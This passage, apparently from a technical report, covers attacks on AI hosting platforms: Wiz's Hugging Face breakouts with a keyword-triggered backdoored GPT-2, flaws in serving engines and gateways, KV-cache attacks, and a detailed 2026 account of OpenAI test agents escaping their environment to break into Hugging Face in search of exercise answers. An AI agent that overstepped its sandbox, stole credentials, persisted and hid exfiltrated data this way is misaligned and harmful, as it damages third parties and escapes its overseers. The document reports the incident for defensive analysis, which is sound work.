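In 2024, researchers at the cloud-security company Wiz tested whether a customer's model could break out of Hugging Face's shared inference service, which lets people try models on the website. They altered a copy of the language model GPT-2 so that loading it gave them a remote command line, uploaded it as a private model, and requested a prediction. Hugging Face ran models saved in the pickle format even when its scanner had marked them as dangerous, because so many users still relied on the format.

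The researchers also built a version that was easier to use. It ran a command only when the prompt contained a keyword they had chosen. Otherwise it answered as GPT-2 would, so anyone trying it with ordinary questions would have noticed nothing unusual.

The researchers' container ran in a Kubernetes cluster on Amazon's cloud. Amazon gives each rented machine a metadata service, an internal address where software on the machine can collect temporary credentials. A container running untrusted code should not be able to reach this service, but the cluster's settings allowed it, which Wiz describes as a fairly common default. The researchers completed the first three steps by collecting the machine's credentials, exchanging them for a cluster token, listing every container in the cluster and reading some of its secrets.

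It is less clear how far Wiz's researchers went into the fourth. Wiz's detailed write-up says that the secrets proved an intruder could move through the cluster, and that the researchers "could gain" access to other customers' models. A shorter entry in Wiz's database of cloud threats says they did gain access to other customers' models, applications and datasets. The write-up doesn't describe them opening any customer's model, so the safer reading is that they held credentials that would have let them in but did not use them.

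Wiz's second test concerned Spaces, Hugging Face's hosted applications. Code that ran when the finished application started was well isolated, but code that ran while the platform was building the container could connect to the internal registry where Hugging Face stored customers' finished containers. Wiz found that it could download or overwrite any of them, including those of other customers.

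This route skipped the second and third steps because the build machine already had the access an intruder would want. Overwriting a container would have put the attacker's code into another customer's application the next time it started. Wiz describes this as a possible attack and does not report overwriting any containers.

Wiz recommended blocking containers from accessing the metadata service and requiring a login even for internal registries. It reports that it worked with Hugging Face to fix the problems, and that Hugging Face adopted Wiz's own monitoring product.

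### Replicate's shared network

An attack through the flaw that Gu and colleagues recalled in Replicate's shared network would have needed even fewer steps, because a malicious application could have reached neighbouring applications directly, without first taking over a machine or a cluster. Gu and colleagues describe only what such an application could have done and do not report an actual attack.

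Replicate seems to have fixed the fault, because their later cluster tests found no known weakness in how it separated networks.

### July 2026: from a dataset to a cluster

On 11 July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI that had left a test environment used an uploaded dataset to get into Hugging Face's production systems. They were looking for the solutions to the security exercises in their test, and had inferred that Hugging Face might store them.

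Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The fullest account is the company's technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July. OpenAI, the other company involved, later published its own detailed technical report.

Hugging Face's dataset workers open uploaded datasets to preview their first rows. The agents found 14 Hugging Face users' tokens in a public dataset on the hub and confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform. They then published a dataset that exploited a flaw in the workers' loading software. One format the software accepts lets a dataset keep part of its contents in a separate file and point to it. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the loader checked web addresses against an approved list but did not check paths on the worker's own disk. The agents pointed the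 dataset at the worker's files, and the preview displayed them, including passwords and tokens.

No code from the dataset ran at this stage, so a scanner looking for dangerous functions would have found none. A second flaw, much like the configuration-file flaws described earlier, let the agents run code. The loader treated some text in a dataset's settings as a template and evaluated any expressions in it.

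The table gives the main events in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC).

| Time (UTC) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July, 04:38 | A worker opens the malicious dataset and returns its own secrets | OpenAI |
| 11 July, 16:07 | The agents run their first command on a worker | OpenAI |
| 11 July, by 19:53 | The agents have root access on a machine | noze |
| 11 July, 20:18 | They take a key to the company's private network from the cluster's secrets | OpenAI |
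| 11 July, 22:43 | A shared credential gives them administrator access to internal clusters | noze |
| 12 July, 09:50 | A forged token works on the internal Xet storage service | OpenAI |
| 12 July, 22:59 | They connect an outside computer to the private network and list source-code repositories | OpenAI |
| 13 July, 00:50 | They download private source code | OpenAI |

The agents eventually ran code on 41 workers, which they controlled through a public dataset on Hugging Face itself. A script on each worker checked the dataset every five seconds for new commands and uploaded the results there. A firewall that blocked only suspicious websites would have allowed this traffic, because the workers were connecting to their own company's site.

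The agents used Amazon's metadata service to get from a worker to its machine, as Wiz had done two years earlier. According to noze, Hugging Face blocked containers across the whole cluster from reaching the metadata service only after the intrusion. Wiz had tested the inference service and the agents attacked the dataset service, so perhaps the earlier fix never covered the dataset service's machines.

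OpenAI reports that one of its agents tried to use a machine's credentials to list the cluster's contents and read its secrets, but was denied access. However, a machine could also request tokens for other programs, including a storage driver, which attaches disks to containers. According to trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*, the driver's permissions included creating containers anywhere in the cluster. The agents used those permissions to create a container with access to a machine's entire disk, which gave them root access. They then set up self-restarting containers on eleven machines, so deleting the containers would not have removed the intruders.

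From there the agents could read the cluster's secrets. One secret held 136 keys, according to trackr.live, including the credential for an internal connector that linked to other clusters. A configuration mistake had put the connector's account in the Kubernetes group with the highest level of access, and several clusters accepted the same credential.

The connector also gave the agents a list of about 54 clusters and other destinations, but the evidence supports administrator access to only one or two clusters.

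### What the agents took

Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the agents accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the security exercises. The agents also read records of customers' searches on the dataset service. Hugging Face found no sign that they accessed other customer content. They also read an internal database, but noze reports that they never wrote to it and that network records rule out a bulk download.

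Some of the stolen data passed through public parts of the hub. In one case, agents downloaded a 16-megabyte private archive, encrypted it, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset, where a visitor would have seen five unreadable files.

The agents used a forged token to obtain a larger file, of 731 megabytes. They had found the key that Hugging Face uses to sign access tokens. Until Hugging Face replaced that key, they could make new valid tokens even if it revoked the ones they had stolen.

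The agents also took credentials for several cloud accounts, Hugging Face's code repositories and its internal messaging service. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, a reconstruction by outside researchers from traces left on public websites, found that the agents searched the company's Slack messages for information about their test. Finally, they downloaded four private repositories of Hugging Face's source code. The name of one, xetcas, suggests it contains code for the Xet storage system.

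### Whether the agents changed any hosted models

The agents gained several kinds of access that might have let them alter models. For each kind, the table compares the possible consequences with what the investigations found.

| Access | What an intruder might have done | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| 14 users' write tokens | Replaced models in those users' accounts | Shared the tokens with other agents |
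| Key for signing storage tokens | Read private files, and perhaps changed files if the key also covers writing | Read a private dataset file |
| Administrator access to clusters | Replaced programs running there | Created containers and copied secrets |
| Write access to source code | Changed software that Hugging Face runs or distributes | Opened a draft pull request |

Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models, datasets or applications. Its evidence is strongest for its own software. According to noze, the company's published containers and packages match their expected hashes, which is a direct check on their contents. The company's first disclosure does not explain how it checked the models. A changed model would normally leave a new commit in its repository's history, but a change made directly in the storage system might not.

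"No tampering" also needs a small qualification for datasets, because the agents used public datasets to pass commands and hide stolen files. OpenAI says an agent "repurposed" one public dataset to hold private data, but doesn't identify the dataset's owner.

OpenAI and Hugging Face describe the attempt on the source code differently. OpenAI reports that the agents used a stolen key to modify a private repository, opened a draft pull request and triggered the repository's automatic build to make it send a signal to an outside server. The pull request led to no merge, release or deployment. According to noze's summary of Hugging Face's timeline, however, a review found no unauthorised commits or branches, although a pull request normally needs both. OpenAI also reports that the agents' branch no longer exists, so the review may have covered only what remained. OpenAI's account is more specific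 and probably more accurate.

No change reached users in either version. The attempt still matters because an automatic build may run code from a proposed change before anyone reviews it, and build systems often hold credentials for publishing software. Anzenna, a security vendor, says a policy on what the build system could execute blocked the agents' malicious build script. It is unclear whether the signal to the outside server got through before that.

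OpenAI doesn't say whether any of the clusters served customers' models, so the administrator access doesn't establish control over three million models. According to Swarm traces, the agents also tried to query language models through Hugging Face's inference services, but this is ordinary use and doesn't change the models.

No model was changed, probably mainly because the agents had no use for a changed model. They spent the weekend looking for answers to a test. Someone who wanted to plant a backdoor in a popular model would have used the same access differently, and we can't tell from this intrusion whether Hugging Face's remaining defences would have stopped them.

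### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face collects alerts from many security tools and uses a language model to pick out the few that deserve attention. The company reports that it first detected the attack through this system, which connected several signals that looked minor on their own.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion late, after the agents had spent most of a weekend inside its systems. They obtained their first secrets early on Saturday, and their last recorded action came on Monday afternoon, after the security team had cut their network access. In its disclosure on Thursday 16 July, the company wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week".

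Accounts of the delay differ. According to noze, several tools raised alerts, but nothing combined them during the attack because their priority was too low. Anzenna says the system combined the alerts correctly but never paged anyone. Both blame the priority of the alerts, but Anzenna's account fits better with Hugging Face's claim that correlated signals flagged the attack. It also fits Hugging Face's later decision to have serious alerts page someone within minutes on any day of the week.

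The language model therefore helped find the attack, but one success is weak evidence that the method works. Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't include the number of false alarms the system raises, and a team that receives hundreds of them each weekend could easily miss a real attack.

Elastic, a company that sells security-monitoring software, worked through the public accounts to list signs that a defender could watch for. The most useful are:

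- a worker that normally reads datasets starts a command line or a download tool
- a program searches its surroundings for passwords and keys
- someone uses a worker's credentials for unusual requests, such as reading many secrets in a row
- a worker contacts a website it has never contacted before.

An intruder has to do all of these things, however the intrusion began. Dataset workers are also easier to watch than a developer's laptop because they do the same few jobs all day, so it is very unusual for one to request a storage driver's token. However, Elastic drew up its list after the event and demonstrated its tools on made-up data based on public reports, so it hasn't shown that its alerts would have caught the agents in time. Watching for the last sign would also have missed commands that arrived through Hugging Face's own website.

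Some signs pointed to an automated intruder. The agents repeated commands that had already worked, sometimes seconds apart. OpenAI's account suggests this happened partly because agents in separate test runs shared techniques on a message board and then tried them for themselves. The agents also followed skilled moves with commands that made no sense, and their searches contained the names of the security tests they were trying to solve. Elastic recommends using such signs to help interpret other alerts, but not blocking activity based on them alone.

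### Reconstructing the attack

Hugging Face had to reconstruct thousands of actions to find out what the agents had touched. Much of the evidence came from outside its own systems. The agents had worked from a computer they had taken over, which belonged to another company's customer, and Hugging Face recovered some of their logs from it while responding to the intrusion. Schneier quotes the company as saying that it matched these logs with its own records from the dataset machines and the hub's API.

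The agents had split, encrypted and compressed much of what they sent, so the logs contained a lot that nobody could read at first. A plain search found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, according to noze. Hugging Face found the rest after working out the encryption key. If it had replaced only the credentials found by the plain search, three-quarters of the stolen ones would still have worked.

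Hugging Face used language models for the decoding and sorting. The models reconstructed the order of events, listed the credentials the agents had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. The company estimates that this took hours instead of days.

It first tried leading commercial models through their providers' services, but the models refused. The work required submitting large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safety systems could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to noze, the models were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Claude Fable.

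Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran a compressed version on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs, some of which might still have worked, from leaving the company.

Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need it, but stressed that it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* adds that defenders should use real malicious material to test any commercial model they plan to rely on, since a model that handles harmless examples well may refuse malicious ones.

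SANS also warned in July that the first accounts came from the companies involved and deserved some scepticism. Better evidence has appeared since. Swarm traces found that the agents had stored pieces of code in almost a million shortened web links, and reconstructed more than 80,000 scripts and other payloads. Hugging Face confirmed that these matched its own findings.

Their work also showed that Hugging Face knew the agents had used link shorteners but had not known about this list of links. The list stayed public for more than two months and contained some of Hugging Face's keys. Hugging Face had revoked the keys in July, so by then they no longer worked. A company that relied on finding every copy of a stolen key, instead of revoking it, could have left these keys usable.

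### Where the accounts disagree

Some of the differences in dates and numbers come from measuring different things. Hugging Face dates the campaign to 9–13 July, about four and a half days, because it counts from the agents' first recorded action on the outside computer. OpenAI dates the break-in at Hugging Face itself to 11–13 July. About 58 hours passed between the first theft of secrets and the last recorded action, which agrees with the two and a half days inside Hugging Face given in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*.

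The widely quoted total of 17,600 actions covers the longer period. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an interactive replay of the attack, gives the exact figure as 17,613, and noze's daily counts add up to the same number. Of those actions, 4,914 took place on 9 and 10 July, before the agents had reached Hugging Face's workers, so at most 12,699 of the recorded actions were part of the intrusion proper. The true number is probably higher, because the records include only what Hugging Face could recover. The 80,000 payloads in Swarm traces are reassembled pieces of data that the agents stored in links, and are counted separately from the actions.

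OpenAI's "under 13 hours" is the time its agents took to get from running code in one worker to administrator and machine-level access across several clusters. The first administrator access came sooner, about six and a half hours after the first command by the times in the table above. That was 18 hours after the first secrets were stolen. OpenAI puts the same step around midnight instead of at 22:43, and the published accounts don't explain the difference.

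The companies also differ on how many clusters the agents had administrator access to. trackr.live quotes Hugging Face as finding that the agents became administrators of two clusters within a second. OpenAI reports administrator-level access to one cluster and a privileged container in another. These may be the same two clusters, with OpenAI applying a stricter definition, but neither description is detailed enough to be sure. The counts of 41 workers and eleven machines are compatible, since one machine can run several workers.

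Hugging Face usually describes a single agent, while OpenAI describes many agents in separate test runs, and Swarm traces puts the number at 700. Hugging Face was the target of the attack, and agents that shared tools and credentials could easily have looked like one intruder to it.

Hugging Face's first disclosure also got one technical detail wrong, or at least described it loosely. It listed two flaws that allowed code to run, but its later timeline and OpenAI's report both show that one of them only exposed files. A defender who read only the first disclosure might have looked for malicious code in datasets and missed how the agents got their first secrets.

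For a week after the attack ended, Hugging Face did not know who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach affected its data. OpenAI dates that contact to 17 July, while Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates it to 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored online and warned the company to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion on its platform, and the companies realised they were investigating the same attack.

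## Flaws in the software that serves many models at once

The agents that broke into Hugging Face had to collect several credentials to get beyond the workers that opened their dataset. An attacker who takes over a serving engine may not need any credentials to reach the models, because the engine has already loaded them and handles every prompt and answer.

### How one server runs several models

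NVIDIA's Triton can run models from different frameworks on the same server, using a separate component, called a backend, for each framework. Triton reads the model's name in each request and passes the request to the right backend.

Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* focuses on the Python backend, one of Triton's most popular backends. The backend's main part receives requests, and a separate helper process loads the model and runs its code. The two exchange data through a region of shared memory, which any program with the right permissions can open if it knows the region's name. Several other backends use the Python backend for part of their work, so a model may depend on it even if the model's owner chose a different backend.

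An operating system separates programs from one another but does little to separate the data inside a single program. To answer a request, the server must have the model's weights in a form it can compute with, read the prompt and write the answer. An attacker who runs code inside the server can therefore use the weights, read the prompts and write the answers of every model the server has loaded. Helper processes give limited protection because the server exchanges prompts and answers with them and often runs them under the same user account.

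The attacker can also change answers without modifying the model's files. The tax model's developer could compare her stored weights with the published hash and find that they match even as the server gives her users false advice.

### The Triton chain

In August 2025, Wiz disclosed three flaws in Triton that an attacker could combine:

1. The attacker sends a request that makes the Python backend fail. The error message includes the full name of the backend's private shared memory.
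2. Triton lets users register shared memory of their own, which saves copying large inputs and outputs. It didn't check who owned a region, so it accepted the private name. The attacker could then read and change the backend's internal memory through ordinary requests.
3. That memory also contains the data that the backend uses to direct its helper process. By altering it, the attacker could corrupt other parts of memory and possibly run code on the server.

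An attacker needed only a network connection to a Triton server with the Python backend, not a password. According to Wiz, the possible consequences include stolen models, intercepted data, altered answers and attacks on other systems in the same network.

Wiz kept the details of step 3 private and wrote only that the chain could "potentially" give an attacker complete control. Step 2 would be serious by itself, because the backend passes requests and answers through the same memory.

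NVIDIA published fixes on 4 August 2025, 81 days after Wiz reported the flaws. Operators need version 25.07 or later of both Triton and the Python backend. Registering shared memory is useful only to programs on the same machine as Triton, so operators can also block outside users from doing it and lose little functionality.

The internal messages between Triton's processes had another weakness. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes a flaw from the Pwn2Own hacking contest. Combined with others, it could let an attacker without a login run code as root. In February 2026, the Zero Day Initiative published a simpler Triton flaw that let anyone who could reach the server disrupt it. Such a crash exposes no data, but it can take every model on the server offline.

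### The same flaw in several engines

A large model may not fit on one processor, so serving engines often divide the work among several processes that send each other messages. In 2024, Oligo Security, a company that sells monitoring software, found that Meta's Llama Stack rebuilt these messages with pickle and didn't check who had sent them. Anyone who could connect to the message port could therefore send a message that ran code.

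Oligo Security then found nearly identical code in other engines, because developers had copied it from one project to another, sometimes line for line. The vulnerable file in SGLang, a popular open-source engine, begins "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's Max Server contains code from both. The table shows how each project had responded by the time Oligo Security published its findings.

| Engine | Response |
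|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with a JSON format in October 2024 |
| vLLM | Made a newer version of its core, without the flaw, the default in May 2025 |
| NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM | Began checking in May 2025 that each message came from a process with a secret key |
| Modular's Max Server | Replaced pickle with a simpler data format in June 2025 |
| SGLang | Made incomplete fixes |
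| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, a research project | Had not fixed the flaw |

These fixes give different amounts of protection. Replacing pickle removes the ability to run code from a message. A secret key blocks senders who don't have it, but if the messages still use pickle, an attacker who takes over one process with the key could use that key to attack the others. The new default did not protect operators who kept running vLLM's old core.

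An attack on one message port reaches the processes and machines that serve a particular model or group of models. The same attack works on every other deployment with the copied code, much like the flaw shared by all four groups in the worked example of a divided engine. Splitting a platform's models between vLLM and SGLang would not have helped in this case. An inventory of software packages wouldn't have revealed the shared code, because it lists the two engines as separate products without showing that one contains a file from the other.

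Oligo Security demonstrated attacks on TensorRT-LLM and Max Server. It also found thousands of ZeroMQ ports open to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to working AI servers. Many unrelated programs also use the ZeroMQ messaging library, so the number of vulnerable engines was probably much lower.

### Escaping from a GPU container

Platforms that let customers run their own containers usually use NVIDIA's Container Toolkit to connect each container to a GPU. The toolkit runs a setup program whenever a container starts. This program runs outside the container with administrator rights on the machine because it has to configure the hardware.

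Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a flaw, CVE-2025-23266, in which the program that sets up containers accepted settings from the container itself. A malicious container could use those settings to make the program load the attacker's code, which gave the attacker root access to the whole machine. The attacker could then steal or alter the models and data of every other customer on that machine.

Each malicious container that starts can compromise one machine. An attacker who can start containers on many machines could take over all of them if they have the same version of the toolkit. The machines don't need to be reachable from the internet, because the attack arrives inside the container.

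Version 1.17.8 of the toolkit fixes the flaw. Many operators install the toolkit through another NVIDIA product, the GPU Operator. Wiz lists GPU Operator versions up to 25.3.1 as vulnerable, while MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) lists versions only up to 25.3.0, so checking the version of the toolkit itself is safer.

This was the second flaw of its kind that Wiz had found in the toolkit in about a year. Wiz also reports that similar container escapes had given it access to sensitive customer data at Replicate and at DigitalOcean, a cloud company. It concludes that platforms should add a stronger barrier between customers, such as a virtual machine, rather than rely on containers alone.

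### Attacks on SGLang and LMDeploy servers

In November 2026, an attacker used a flaw in SGLang to break into NEAR AI, a company that sells private access to AI models. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the attacker ran code on one server, then reached other parts of the company's infrastructure.

Most of the confirmed losses were outside that server. The attacker downloaded account details for about 100 users of a discontinued chat service, and the chat histories, settings and logs of 18 AI agents on an older system. Logs also exposed two customers' API keys, which NEAR AI revoked.

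On 8 November, the attacker could also have watched users' requests as the server processed them, including requests in NEAR AI's confidential mode. Confidential computing uses special hardware to keep a program's memory private from the rest of the machine. It presumably didn't help here because the attacker controlled the engine, which has to read prompts to answer them.

NEAR AI hasn't identified the flaw the attacker used, but there are at least two candidates. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-111391* (2026), published in October, describes one that let remote attackers run code in SGLang versions 0.5.10 to 0.5.22. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-7304* describes another that affects only servers with an optional feature turned on. However, SGLang's developers recommend that feature for serving DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4, so operators may be more exposed than "optional" suggests. The attacker could also have used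 a different flaw.

Attackers have also tried to use a serving engine to explore the network behind it. LMDeploy, an engine from Shanghai AI Laboratory, can fetch an image from a web address in a user's request. Before version 0.12.3, it didn't check whether the address belonged to an internal system, so a user could make the server send requests to systems that outsiders can't reach.

The cloud-security company Sysdig set up a vulnerable LMDeploy server as a decoy. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) reports that someone attacked the server 12 hours and 31 minutes after GitHub published the flaw in its main database. Over eight minutes, the attacker tried to collect the machine's cloud credentials from Amazon's metadata service and looked for databases and an administration page. The attacker also tried a command that disconnects the engines in a cluster from each other, which could have interrupted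 the models they served.

The server was a decoy, so nobody lost data, but the attempt shows how little time operators have to install a fix. They may have slightly more time than the headline figure, because LMDeploy's developers had published the flaw on their project page three days earlier. An operator who followed that page had three and a half days.

### Gateways and the keys they hold

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that businesses install on their own machines to connect their applications to OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers. An attacker who controls a gateway like this can read or change all the traffic passing through it and steal the keys it holds for those providers. The attacker can't alter the providers' models, but can control the company's use of all of them.

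On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the main download site for Python software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran in its build service. Attackers had compromised Trivy, and LiteLLM believes they used it to steal the credentials for publishing new versions. They uploaded both versions directly to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's normal release process.

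The malicious code searched each computer for passwords, cloud credentials and cluster tokens. It encrypted them and sent them to a web address that looked as if it belonged to LiteLLM. According to FutureSearch (2026), the company that first reported the attack to PyPI, the code could also spread to Kubernetes clusters. In version 1.82.8, it ran whenever Python started, even if the user's program did not use LiteLLM.

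FutureSearch had trouble warning other users. Someone using the LiteLLM owner's account closed the public report, and hundreds of automated accounts filled the discussion with spam. FutureSearch took this as a sign that the attackers controlled the owner's account.

LiteLLM estimates that the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. It still advises anyone who installed LiteLLM before 16:00 to check their installation, perhaps because other download services had kept copies. Customers who used the official container image were safe because it uses fixed versions of its components.

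Mercor, a company that supplies training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, confirmed a breach linked to the attack. Fortune (2026) mentions unconfirmed reports that the thieves may have obtained some of those customers' datasets. The hacking group Lapsus$ said it had hundreds of gigabytes of Mercor's data. A Mercor spokesperson did not immediately respond to The Record's questions about the claim.

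Later estimates may overstate the damage done through LiteLLM. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* reports that the attack may have exposed more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 build pipelines. However, SOCRadar found that 95% of the organisations were already in the stolen data before the malicious LiteLLM versions existed, because the thieves had been collecting credentials through Trivy for days. About 125 organisations first appeared afterwards, although some of the others may have lost additional data through LiteLLM. The 434,000 figure also seems to count stolen files rather than pipelines, since the archive that eSecurity Planet describes contained 433,909 files.

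### Flaws in LiteLLM itself

A month later, LiteLLM's developers disclosed a flaw in how the gateway checked users' keys. The gateway inserted whatever the user sent as a key directly into a database query. An attacker without a valid key could send database commands instead and read the stored keys.

Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-42208*, recorded the first attempt to exploit this flaw 36 hours after it appeared in GitHub's main database. The attacker went directly to the three tables that hold the gateway's keys, the providers' keys and the gateway's settings, and ignored the tables about users and teams. Clark saw no sign that the attacker obtained a working key.

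Another flaw let anyone with a valid key, even one with few permissions, run commands on the gateway's machine. MITRE's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026) lists versions from 1.74.2 to just before 1.83.7 as vulnerable. Many of the same versions had the database flaw, so an attacker could perhaps have used that flaw to steal a key and then run commands with it.

Version 1.83.7 fixes both flaws. In *Security Update*, Dholakia and Jaffer recommend 1.83.10 and advise operators of exposed gateways to review their database's query history. In March, LiteLLM had told users to stay on version 1.82.6 or earlier until it could verify a newer one. Version 1.82.6 didn't contain the credential-stealing code, but it did have both flaws, so users who stayed on it would have remained vulnerable. Version 1.83.0, the first clean release after the attack, also had both flaws.

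More flaws have followed. Palmer (2026), in *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool*, reported two in October.

### Which flaws attackers have used

Attackers have exploited some of these flaws, while others are known only from researchers' work. In May 2026, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added LiteLLM's database flaw to its public list of flaws that attackers have exploited (Paganini, 2026, *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM*). It added the command flaw on 8 June. Capstone Technologies Group's *LiteLLM Gateway Flaws Let Attackers Deploy XMRig on AI Infrastructure* summarises Microsoft research on attackers who combined the command flaw with another to steal API keys and mine cryptocurrency.

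| Flaw or attack | Reach | Evidence of use | What a defender might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triton chain | Every model on one server | Researchers' findings | An outside user registers shared memory, or an error message contains an internal name |
| Copied message code | The processes and machines of one deployment | Demonstrations on two engines | An unfamiliar machine connects to a message port |
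| GPU container escape | Every container on one machine | Demonstration | The setup program loads a file from inside a container |
| SGLang flaw at NEAR AI | One server, then internal systems | Real attack | The engine starts a command line or contacts systems it doesn't normally use |
| LMDeploy flaw | Internal services and cloud credentials | Attempt on a decoy | The engine contacts an internal address |
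| LiteLLM database flaw | Every key stored in the gateway | CISA's list | A user's key contains database commands |
| LiteLLM command flaw | The gateway's machine and all its traffic | CISA's list | The gateway starts an unfamiliar program |
| Malicious LiteLLM versions | Every computer that installed them, and whatever its credentials open | Real attack | Build logs show version 1.82.7 or 1.82.8 |

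Early reports of no known attacks are weak evidence that a flaw has not been exploited since. CISA recorded no exploitation of the GPU container escape, but it made that assessment on 18 July 2025, the day after Wiz published the flaw. PointGuard AI's *vLLM Serving Framework Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution* found no confirmed attacks through CVE-2026-22778, a serious vLLM flaw, at the time of its disclosure. Neither finding covers the following months, when attackers could use the published details.

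The engine's log would not record some of these attacks. A container escape happens before the container's engine has started, so only monitoring on the machine itself could detect it. An attacker who controls an engine or a gateway may also be able to edit its log, which is a good reason to copy each entry to a separate system as soon as it is written.

Network connections are among the easiest things to check. Sysdig expects a serving engine to make no connections to internal addresses in normal operation. Some deployments keep a cache or database on the internal network, and their operators would have to list those as exceptions. A gateway needs to contact only its providers and a few internal services. An alert for any other address would have caught the malicious LiteLLM versions, but a person reading the log could easily have mistaken the attackers' address for LiteLLM's own.

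Providers' bills can reveal a stolen key even if the thief has erased every trace from the gateway. Clark recommends looking for requests from unfamiliar addresses. An operator can also compare the gateway's token totals with the provider's. If the gateway's log shows 10 million tokens sent to a provider in a day but the provider charges for 14 million, someone may be using the key elsewhere, or the gateway may be adding text to prompts. Checking a few individual requests would help distinguish the two, because added text makes each prompt longer than the one the application sent. Comparing totals won't detect an attacker who only reads the prompts, because reading them doesn't change the token count.

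## Attacks through the cache that users of a served model share

An attacker can change another customer's answer, or learn what that customer asked, without taking over the serving engine. Engines save work by keeping results from earlier requests in a KV cache, and many let one customer's request reuse results from another's. Three studies in 2026 found ways to corrupt or misdirect this reuse, and a fourth showed how much response times reveal about the cache's contents.

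### How two users share a cache

When a language model processes a prompt, it computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each token at every layer. It uses the keys to determine which earlier tokens matter for the next one, and the values to carry their information forward. A token's key and value depend only on that token and the text before it, so two prompts that start the same way produce the same keys and values up to the point where they differ.

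Suppose the tax application puts the same 100 tokens of instructions, its system prompt, before every question. vLLM splits the text into blocks of 16 tokens, so the instructions fill six blocks and the first four places of a seventh. When Maria asks about her pension, her question fills the rest of the seventh block. When Tom asks about his company car a minute later, vLLM finds the first six blocks in its cache and starts computing at the seventh.

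The saving can be large. Addagada (2026) found in *Governing the KV Cache* that the wait for the first token of an answer fell from 149.6 milliseconds to 32.8 when two prompts shared their first 2,119 tokens.

To find a block again, the engine labels it with a hash:

**h_0 = H(tokens of block 0)**

**h_j = H(h_{j-1}, tokens of block j)**

H is the hash function. The input to each hash includes the previous hash, so a block matches only if all the text before it matches too. Maria's and Tom's requests have the same hashes from h_0 to h_5 and different ones from h_6 onwards.

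Nothing in the formula identifies the user. If Maria adds a confidential letter after the instructions and Tom sends the same letter in the same place, his request reuses her blocks. He can tell from the faster answer that someone else has sent the letter, although he doesn't see any text he didn't already have.

The chained hash protects Tom's answer because he receives exactly the values his own request would have produced, so Maria can't influence his answer by choosing what to send. To change the answer, an attacker has to alter the stored values, find an engine with looser matching rules, or make Tom's request read the wrong block.

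### Why the damage stays with one model

Cached values are useful only to the model whose weights produced them, so a corrupted block from the tax model can change that model's later answers but not those of other models on the platform. vLLM can also include an adapter's identifier in the hash, which separates the cached values of adapters that share a base model. In an engine designed to reuse cached values between related models, a corrupted block could change the answers of those models too.

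A corrupted block therefore affects only one model. It could still affect many people, because everyone who uses the tax application sends the same system prompt. An attacker could also repeat the attack on other models, one at a time.

### Flipping a bit in a shared block

Rowhammer is a weakness in memory chips that lets a program flip bits in neighbouring rows of memory by reading one row over and over, even if those rows belong to another program. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (Yamamoto and Matsuura, 2026) studies what would happen if a tenant used Rowhammer to flip one bit in a cached system prompt.

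The researchers flipped bits in software instead of attacking real memory, and assumed that an attacker could flip any bit. In 2,400 trials on Qwen3-8B, they tested every position in the model's 16-bit values. Depending on the position, one flip changed between 20% and 92% of the answers to requests that shared the block.

After flips at 13 of the 16 positions, the model almost always kept producing fluent text. In one case, it suggested "Oxygen" instead of "Helium" as an example of an atom's name. Flips at the other three positions sometimes produced nonsense, which is much easier to notice.

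Most of the fluent changes were small differences in wording, and the attacker in the experiment had no way to choose the new answer. An attacker therefore couldn't use this method to make the tax model recommend a particular company.

The errors also persisted. In tests on Qwen3-8B and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, Yamamoto and Matsuura sent 100 requests after each of 240 flips. The flips affected later requests about as often as earlier ones. Engines discard the least recently used blocks first, so a popular system prompt can stay in the cache indefinitely. In a separate test of 120 flips, the flips never affected requests with a different system prompt.

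Yamamoto and Matsuura reported the problem to vLLM's developers in April 2026 and proposed a fix. The developers declined it because they didn't consider the attack plausible in current deployments. Researchers had flipped bits in GPU memory with Rowhammer, but nobody had shown that an attacker could flip bits in a chosen block of a shared prompt.

### HijackKV: reusing text out of context

With exact matching, the engine often repeats work it could have reused. If Maria and Tom both include the same company FAQ but put different text before it, the hashes differ and the engine processes the FAQ twice. Position-independent caching avoids this by looking up a passage by its own tokens alone, in effect dropping h_{j-1} from the formula. LMCache, a commercial caching product, offers this.

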